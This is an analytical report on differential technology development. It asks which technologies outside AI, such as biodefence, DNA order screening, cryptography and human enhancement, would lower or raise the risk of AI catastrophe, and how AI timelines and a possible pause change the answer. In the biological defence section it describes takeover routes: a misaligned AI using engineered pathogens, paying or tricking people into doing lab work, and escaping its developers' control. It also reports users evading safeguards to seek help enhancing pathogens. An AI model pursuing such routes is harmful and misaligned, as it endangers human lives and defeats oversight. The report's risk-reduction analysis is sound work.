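# Which non-AI technologies would lower or raise the risk of an AI catastrophe if they came sooner

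## How could a technology that is not AI change the risk from AI?

Differential technology development is a strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Since the early 2000s, its supporters have discussed it mostly in connection with nanotechnology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, the proposed protections include better vaccines, secure software, new cryptography, human enhancement, brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain) and settlements in space. Progress outside AI can also raise the risk. Cheaper rockets, for example, could carry computing hardware into orbit, where governments might find it harder to control.

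### Misuse and takeover

In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes mass death or people permanently lose control to it. It could result from misuse, when people use AI to cause harm on purpose. For example, a small group might ask a capable model to help design a pathogen. It could also result from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. An AI takeover would occur if misaligned AI gained lasting control over the world against human wishes. People who worry about takeover are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the thinking work people do, or superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of it.

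*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts harms by the remedies that work against them. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and gives less attention to mistakes, which ordinary testing can greatly reduce, and to structural risks, which often need an approach tailored to each. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report divides risks similarly, into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks.

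A technology may protect against misuse of AI but do little to prevent an AI takeover, or the reverse. Air filters in buildings work against a terrorist's pathogen whether or not AI helped design it, but a superintelligence bent on control could look for a method that doesn't depend on the air. Human enhancement may do the reverse. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, explains why he thinks brain-computer interfaces and similar tools might help people hold their own against a rogue superintelligence while giving malicious people new powers.

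The same tension exists in AI research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI do what its users want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because some users want to do great harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

Nielsen would put less weight on the distinction. He thinks the amount of power a system gives its operator or itself matters more, and that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would also be a disaster in the hands of a doomsday cult. He seems right to warn against relaxing when only one of the two problems is solved. His view is less helpful for judging a defence, because a defence has to work against a particular kind of attacker, and a cult and a superintelligence differ enormously in skill.

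### How the idea developed

The term "differential technological development" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper argues that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, some country or company will probably develop it even if others agree to a ban. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal when the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

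Even if a technology is inevitable, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. Bostrom argues this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Differential technological development*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. He is answering the objection that steering technology is futile because anything feasible will eventually get built. He calls a version of this idea the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom also noticed that scientists raise the futility objection when a government proposes to cut their funding, but almost never when it proposes an increase.

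In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, points out that nothing obvious required vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages. Had they come first, the New World might have escaped its massive pandemics. Sandberg also reviewed attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers. Bans tend to hold when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail for cheap, light technologies that many people want. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Nielsen (2024) accepts this in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* but thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

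In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence in his list of technologies that were already worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against all the other risks, especially nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would call work on it protective. He wonders whether such lists mostly reflect what people happened to fear at the time.

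*Differential technological development*, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, put numbers on Bostrom's claim in 2015. It used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spread evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. If safe advanced AI would make those other risks negligible, getting it a year earlier would avoid 0.16 points of risk but leave one less year to prepare. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 points to 2.5, each lost year of preparation would add 0.125 points, so getting advanced AI sooner would slightly reduce the total risk.

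A small change in assumptions can reverse this result. For someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else together, speeding AI up by a year does net harm if it raises the risk from AI by more than about 0.12% of its starting value. GiveWell had little confidence in the survey's figures and called the net effect unclear. A more durable lesson is that the order in which technologies arrive matters. If advanced AI were due in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, speeding up AI would not change the risk from nanotechnology, because AI would arrive first anyway. Similarly, moving a defence from 2060 to 2055 protects nobody from a danger that arrives in 2035.

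Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, a group that included Sandberg, turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into a proposal for governments and research funders. Their model was climate policy. As they put it in the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022), the preferential advance of low-emission technologies shows that some technologies reduce the risks from others, while some are "low-risk substitutes" for them. In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of helpful technology, and Sandberg supplies examples:

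- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture on a coal plant is one, and so are the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. (The military resented the locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros, which suggests how well safety works as an afterthought.)
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it does, as seat belts do for cars.
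- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk. Solar power can replace coal.

In their December 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues described the approach more modestly, as one way to generate options that does not replace wider governance of innovation. Others have since added conditions. Vitalik Buterin, for example, favours defensive technologies that do not concentrate power in his d/acc programme.

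### Ways to lower the risk and ways to raise it

Applied to AI, these categories need some stretching. A technology outside AI could lower the risk of catastrophe in at least five ways:

- It could block an attack. Better vaccines and pathogen sensors would blunt an engineered pandemic.
- It could help people survive one. A self-sustaining colony on another planet might outlast a disaster on Earth.
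- It could make agreements checkable. Cryptography might let an inspector confirm that a rival's data centre respects a limit without learning its secrets.
- It could make people more capable. Enhanced researchers might solve the problem of alignment sooner.
- It could replace the demand for AI. If brain emulations could do the scientific work that companies want from AGI, there would be less reason to build AGI.

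Blocking and surviving are defence in the ordinary sense, and they matter only once somebody or something attacks. Checkable agreements and substitutes act earlier, because they could keep a dangerous system from being built at all. They can therefore be useful without defeating a superintelligence, but they depend on governments and companies choosing to hold back. Greater human capability fits none of the three categories well, because safety researchers, AI developers and criminals could all use it. In a footnote to *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom conceded that intelligence enhancement could make evil people better at being evil.

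An outside technology can also raise the risk in three main ways. One is by improving the inputs to AI, as when cheaper electricity and better chips let developers train larger models sooner. Another is spillover, in which work on one technology has the unwanted effect of advancing AI or another danger. For example, a project that maps the brain in order to emulate it might teach AI developers how brains learn. Spillover can be very hard to predict. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar, and the military censors let him publish the work openly because they saw no value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber, as Sandberg recounts.

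Finally, a technology can help attackers or provoke a race. Tools for redesigning viruses are used in gene therapy but could also help bioterrorists. Even a purely defensive technology can be destabilising. Nielsen notes that critics of Ronald Reagan's plan for a defence against long-range missiles argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more tempted to strike first, and that its rivals might do something rash before the defence was ready.

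### Objections to steering technology

A foundation that wants to identify protective technologies decades ahead may not do much better than the Cold War censors who failed to recognise stealth technology in material they were reviewing. Nielsen reports that some well-informed people tell him brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, while others who are equally well informed find them obviously offensive. Experts can also misjudge a technology they have built themselves. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because a lithium isotope they believed inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen (2026) uses this case in *Which Future?* to show how dangerous possibilities can lie hidden in nature.

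Sandberg replies that people can still foresee some of a technology's effects, even if unreliably. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology (it was obvious that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one), when progress comes in small steps, and when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. He adds that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but disagree less about what would make it safer. This reply works well for air filters and software patches, whose effects are direct, but is much weaker for brain emulation or intelligence enhancement, where nearly all the benefit depends on what other people later do with the technology.

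Poor foresight becomes more dangerous when many people can act on it separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why with a small model. Suppose *N* well-meaning people can each launch a project whose true value is *V*, and that *V* is negative, so that nobody should. Each of them estimates *V* with an independent random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. One person wrongly judges the project worthwhile when the error exceeds −*V*, which has probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of the *N* makes this mistake is

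*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and *V* = −1, a lone decision-maker wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The person who most overestimates the project determines whether it goes ahead. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin who thought a few could do little harm.

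Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, require a higher estimated value before acting alone, or defer to a vote or an institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they halted research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines the following February. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this approach has a drawback, because people who acted alone have sometimes done good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, but he would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked them.

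For protective projects, Sandberg reverses the argument. If a project is beneficial, it does not matter that most funders wrongly reject it, because it needs only one funder to judge it correctly. But no funder knows beforehand whether *V* is positive or negative. A foundation that ignores everyone's advice risks little more than its money when it funds an unfashionable vaccine, but it may give AI developers a new design when it funds brain emulation. Other funders' refusal to support the emulation work is some evidence that the foundation has misjudged.

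Companies readily supply safety when the danger to customers is immediate and visible. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes in its first year and its sales never recovered, while rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this feedback a safety loop. It works badly for harms that are slow, diffuse, hard to measure or borne by third parties. Early refrigerators leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which were safe in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. By Nielsen's account, it took decades to understand the damage and an international treaty to stop it. The safety loop also works badly for most protection against an AI catastrophe, because whoever buys it protects many people who pay nothing.

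That is a reason for governments and philanthropists to provide funding, and sometimes their funding has been very successful. Solar power was at first too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Sandberg cites a 20% fall in the price of solar modules for every doubling of the total shipped, and steady support brought the price down until solar could compete, though this took decades. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably achieved their goals at least a decade earlier than would otherwise have happened, but each took a noticeable share of the US budget.

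The hardest objection to answer is that most knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. For example, gene therapy requires learning how to make a virus evade the immune system, which also teaches something about making a worse virus. Nielsen concludes that any sufficiently deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Computer security already has this problem, since rules against harmful uses of AI can also slow the people who use it to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

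Nielsen also supplies the best answer to this objection, which is the way societies deal with fire. They make the surroundings safer with better materials, smoke detectors, inspections and building codes, rather than trying to invent a match that can't burn down a house. In the United States, this cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Installing a sprinkler doesn't teach an arsonist anything useful, so the objection applies most strongly to basic science and design tools, and only weakly to equipment installed where an attack would happen. However, installation on that scale is slow, and Nielsen worries that superintelligence would uncover new threats faster than institutions can respond.

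### What to ask of each technology

These arguments leave three questions to put to any technology that someone proposes to speed up.

To count as protective, a technology should directly prevent or reduce the harm, as a vaccine does with an infection. Its protection against misuse of AI has to be assessed separately from its protection against AI takeover.

To change the risk, a technology has to be in wide use before the critical period, the years in which AI first becomes able to cause or carry out a catastrophe. Whether it arrives in time depends on AI timelines (forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive) and on whether governments impose a pause, an enforced halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI. A technology that improves on an existing technical core is much more likely to be ready than one that still needs a scientific breakthrough.

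Work on a protective technology may also add to the risk by giving AI developers better inputs or new ideas, or by helping someone obtain a weapon. This may happen years before the protection is ready.

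## Which technologies could be ready in time?

Speeding up a protective technology helps only if the critical period begins after the technology's new completion date but before its original one. If the period begins earlier, the technology is still too late, and if it begins later, the technology would have been ready anyway.

### A formula for timing

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the critical period has come by year *t*. Suppose a technology would be in wide use in year *T*, and extra funding brings that forward by *d* years. The chance that the critical period begins within the years gained is *F*(*T*) − *F*(*T* − *d*). If the technology, once ready, lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *r* percentage points, and spillover from the work raises it by *s* points, then

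benefit = *r* × [*F*(*T*) − *F*(*T* − *d*)] − *s*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that the critical period has come is 40% by 2028, 60% by 2030, 90% by 2045 and 91% by 2047. Installing air filters would remove 5 points of risk, and funders can bring this forward from 2030 to 2028. Human enhancement would remove 50 points, and they can bring it forward from 2047 to 2045. Leaving spillover aside, speeding up the filters helps only if the critical period comes between 2028 and 2030. The chance of that is 20%, so the speed-up removes 1 point of risk on average. Speeding up enhancement helps only if the period comes between 2045 and 2047, which has a 1% chance, so it removes half a point. Speeding up enhancement does less good even though enhancement protects ten times as well, because the critical period will probably have come long before 2045.

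A pause reverses the ranking. Suppose it lowers the chances to 5% by 2028, 6% by 2030, 40% by 2045 and 50% by 2047 (also invented):

| | Filters, 2030 to 2028 | Enhancement, 2047 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed once ready | 5 points | 50 points |
| Chance the speed-up matters, no pause | 20% | 1% |
| Benefit, no pause | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Chance the speed-up matters, with a pause | 1% | 10% |
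| Benefit, with a pause | 0.05 points | 5 points |

A funder who doesn't know whether there will be a pause can average the two cases, weighting each by its probability. With these numbers, enhancement is the better choice if the chance of a pause exceeds about 9%. If spillover from the enhancement work added 0.6 points of risk, the work would do net harm without a pause but still be well worth doing with one.

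The formula works best for dangers that come all at once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between step risks, which come with a single event, and state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. An AI takeover is a step risk, so a defence that arrives afterwards is worthless. Misuse is more like a state risk, because terrorists could attack in any year after AI becomes able to help them. If they had a 1% chance of succeeding each year and a vaccine programme halved it, each year of earlier deployment would reduce the total risk by about half a percentage point, even if the programme started after AI could already help them. Arriving late is therefore a more serious problem for defences against takeover than for defences against misuse.

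*T* also has to be the year in which a technology comes into wide use, which can be long after its invention. Somebody has to test a new defence, manufacture it, pay for it, install it and persuade people to use it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world's population was still unvaccinated a year after the design. Protecting half of all hospitals against cyberattacks may also reduce the risk by less than half, because an attacker can choose a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

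### How soon might the critical period come?

Some well-informed people think AGI could come within three years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a lower standard than matching experts in every profession.

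Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance of this at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

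He gave a higher number, one in three, for the chance that without any slowdown, someone will have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). An AI may have that power without using it, but this figure is more relevant to the timing formula because the critical period starts when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe.

Some evidence for short timelines comes from inside a leading AI company, Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most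 of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

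The group's forecasts have moved in both directions, which is a reason not to base a plan on any one of them. In January 2026, The Independent reported that the group had moved its expected date for superintelligence about three years later, to 2034. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved forecasts for fully automated coding more than a year earlier, because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected.

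A larger panel expects AGI much later. In April and May 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI comes by then, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. On these estimates, bringing a technology forward from 2050 to 2039 would have about a 20% chance of mattering, because that is the chance that AGI arrives between those dates. On the AI Futures Project's estimates, it would have almost no chance of mattering unless governments slowed AI down.

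The panel's dates may be too late for this purpose, for two reasons. First, its definition requires an AI that is commercially available, outperforms 90% of human professionals at nearly all non-physical work in every such occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. An AI could help design a pathogen, or escape its developers' control, without meeting that standard. Second, the same panel has underestimated AI progress before. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. AI systems helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts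 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is a good reason to expect offices and hospitals to change slowly. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because a terrorist can use AI before a whole profession adopts it, while a defence usually works only once institutions have adopted it. Slow adoption could therefore delay protection more than attacks. Kapoor and colleagues call society's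 resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

### What would a pause change?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and described year by year how this might happen. Its six authors recommend the plan but say it is not their best guess about the future. Without it, they expect AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years.

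In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would have arrived. The deal prohibits a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research quickly build ever more capable successors. AI development continues at closer to its historical pace. Companies publish their research, including their training methods, so that outsiders can look for mistakes and dozens of other companies can catch up. According to Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers that make a model work. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy computing hardware that the other has built since signing, for example with remote kill switches. The deal depends on each country being able to check what the other is doing.

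A delay of this kind would give developers of defences against takeover about ten more years to prepare them. It would help much less with defences against misuse. Even with the slowdown, Kokotajlo expects the economy to roughly double every year by the mid-2030s, with only 8% of Americans in paid work (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him). AI that can do most of the country's work could also help a terrorist, unless developers prevent it. Vaccines and air filters would therefore be needed as early as without the deal, or earlier if open research made dangerous abilities easier to copy.

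Ten years is also too short for some technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Bostrom notes that they want a treaty with no end date and a team of genetically engineered people to work on the problem. Genetically engineered children born in 2030 would be ten years old in 2040, too young to join such a team.

The deal may never happen. Axios cites a gridlocked Congress, a Trump administration that only recently took an interest in AI safety, and tension with China. Kokotajlo answers that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought politicians might never connect AI with China policy. If they did come to fear superintelligence, the reader thought, the US government would be more likely to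 take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands. Semafor reports that supporters of rapid progress reject the premise that superintelligence would be so dangerous.

A pause also exposes the world to its other dangers for longer. McAleese estimated both effects. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He also guessed that each further year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about 1 percentage point. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he put the state risks from nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters at only about 0.003 percentage points a year. If these were the only other dangers, a pause could safely last for centuries.

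Engineered pandemics and other future technologies make delaying AI riskier. Ord's estimates of the risk from these add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year, far less than the 1 point by which McAleese thinks a year of research would lower the risk from AI. McAleese concludes that delay probably lowers the total risk at first, but that this could change once alignment research has diminishing returns or another dangerous technology is close to being developed.

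GiveWell's 2015 calculation, which slightly favoured faster AI, differs mainly because it assumed that a year of preparation would remove only 0.125 points of risk. McAleese calls his own figure very uncertain, and no experiment could show which figure is closer to the truth. On his argument, biological defence has a second use because it makes a long pause safer by reducing the danger from pandemics.

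### Could AI speed up the other technologies?

If AI makes research much faster, a technology that seems twenty years away might take only five. This speedup is already happening in purely theoretical work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and major results about the limits of algebraic computation. A 16-year-old solved several combinatorics problems with AI tools on her laptop. People still chose the questions and supplied the initial strategies.

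Cryptographers and programmers can benefit directly, since much of their work consists of proofs and code. Most protective technologies also need steps that take place outside a computer. Suppose a fraction *p* of the time to deploy a technology is thinking work, and AI makes that work *k* times faster. The whole project then takes

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*

of its original time. If a ten-year project consists of four years of design and six of testing, building and approval, making the design work 100 times faster shortens the project to just over six years. Even instant design could not bring it below six.

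Software has a similar problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October 2026 study, reported by Ars Technica, in which programmers using AI wrote more code but did not ship more software, because people still had to review the code. Other bottlenecks are harder to remove. A trial that has to follow volunteers for a year cannot finish sooner, and a child with an enhanced genome needs about two decades to grow up. Factories need land, machines and electricity. Regulators can move faster if governments let them, but if they do so by skipping tests, a faulty defence may reach millions of people.

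AI can help somewhat with the slow steps. Better predictions would mean fewer failed trials, and robots could build factories around the clock. But AI that can run much of the physical economy is likely to arrive around the same time as AI that can cause a catastrophe, or later. So if companies are racing, the help with construction may come too late. That help would be far more useful under the AI Futures Project's plan, because the world would have years of very capable AI before anyone built a superintelligence.

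This affects what is worth funding now. If AI will soon be able to design a vaccine in an afternoon, funding another human team to design them adds little. It would be more useful to build spare factories, set up clinical trial networks, agree on emergency rules with regulators and install filters. AI can speed up this work the least, and the work has to be finished before a good design can protect anyone.

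### Does late work still pay?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who supports human intelligence enhancement, thinks that work on slow technologies is worthwhile even for people who expect AGI fairly soon. He argues in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) that nobody knows when AGI will cause a catastrophe or how long a plan to prevent it will take, so starting earlier always has some chance of preventing a catastrophe that a later start would not.

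His formula extends the one above to a plan of unknown length. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability density for the plan taking *t* years, and let *F* now be the chance that the catastrophe has happened by a given year. Starting in year *s*₁ instead of year *s*₂ has a benefit of

∫ *f*(*t*) × [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

The reduction in risk from starting sooner is the chance that the catastrophe falls between the earlier and later finishing dates, averaged over all possible lengths of the plan. Starting *n* years sooner reduces the risk by roughly *n* times the yearly chance of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish.

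Benson-Tilsen applies this to a plan in which enhanced people solve the alignment problem. He assumes that they have no chance of success for the first 20 years after the enhancement method exists, and then need ten stages of research averaging two years each, so the plan takes 40 years on average. He also assumes a 5% chance each year that AGI causes ruin, if it hasn't already. Having the method in 5 years instead of 10 then reduces the risk of ruin by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 1.8 points. These reductions are large given that, under his assumptions, AGI would usually cause ruin before the plan succeeded.

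He points out that the figures rest on generous simplifications. He assumes that catastrophe is certain without the plan, that the plan does not affect the timing of AGI, and that enhanced people would very probably succeed within 50 years. His constant 5% a year also leaves about a 28% chance that AGI has not caused ruin after 25 years, and all the benefit of having the method in 5 years instead of 10 comes from those cases.

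The benefit almost disappears if the yearly chance is much higher, closer to the fast forecasts of late 2026. At 30% a year, the same formula gives a benefit of about one in two million for having the method in 5 years instead of 10, compared with about 3.6 points at 3% a year. Someone who gives the fast case an 80% chance and the slow case a 20% chance should still expect a benefit of about 0.7 points, almost all of it from the slow case.

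So Benson-Tilsen's argument holds only for people who take slow progress or a long pause seriously. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he similarly urged people to work on what would help if AGI came in 20 or 50 years, as well as within ten. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each timeline by its probability and by how much good a given effort could do if that timeline came true. A donor with little influence over what AI companies do in the next two years may do more good by preparing for a less likely future in which AGI is decades away. McAleese is more doubtful about enhancement in particular. He writes that if AI progress is fast, the first enhanced researchers will probably not be ready before superintelligence. He suggests training more ordinary researchers and breaking alignment into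 smaller problems that they can start on today.

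## How much would better biological defence protect us?

Biological defence is much more practical than human enhancement because factories already make much of what it needs, such as masks and air filters. It could also help in an unusually wide range of catastrophes, since engineered disease appears in accounts of both AI misuse and AI takeover.

Someone who wants to kill huge numbers of people might choose a contagious disease because it spreads by itself. Steph Guerra, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, writes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks have instead used substances such as anthrax or ricin, which harmed dozens of people at a time and did not spread from person to person. Guerra worries that AI could help attackers make viruses that do spread.

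A misaligned AI might choose disease because it kills people but leaves computers and power stations intact. An AI without robots could pay people to do the laboratory work or trick them into it. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a misaligned AI kills most of humanity with engineered pathogens once robots can run the economy. An AI that still needed human workers to keep its power on would have less reason to kill them, though it could threaten to. Nearly all the evidence on biological defences concerns human attackers, and people disagree about whether the defences would work against a superintelligence.

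### How likely is an engineered epidemic?

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert gave these answers:

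- 0.3% as a baseline.
- 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus.
- 0.4% in that influenza case if two safeguards were in place. AI companies would have to keep their best models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules), and companies that make DNA would have to screen customers and orders.

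If the risk stayed at 1.25% a year for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12%, compared with about 4% if it stayed at 0.4% a year. So the experts think fairly ordinary safeguards could remove most of the danger that AI adds.

Most of them thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Given that result, their answers, taken literally, would put the yearly risk at about 1.5%.

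A later experiment suggests that this is too high. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's usefulness in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without it. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

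The novices' results show that giving good answers about laboratory work is different from getting a beginner to do it well. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, because AI models have improved greatly since then and the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. The forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the others succeeded.

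Forecasters also disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would also be far smaller than COVID-19, and neither survey gives a probability for an AI catastrophe.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins.

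### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves, so these companies have a chance to stop an attack before anyone has a pathogen. Under the legal screening requirement Guerra describes, a company would check that the customer is a legitimate researcher, keep a record that investigators could trace, and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. She wants the same rules for sales of machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

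The heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026, and US legislators have proposed making it compulsory. Until screening is compulsory, if a careful supplier refuses a suspicious order, the customer can try a less careful supplier.

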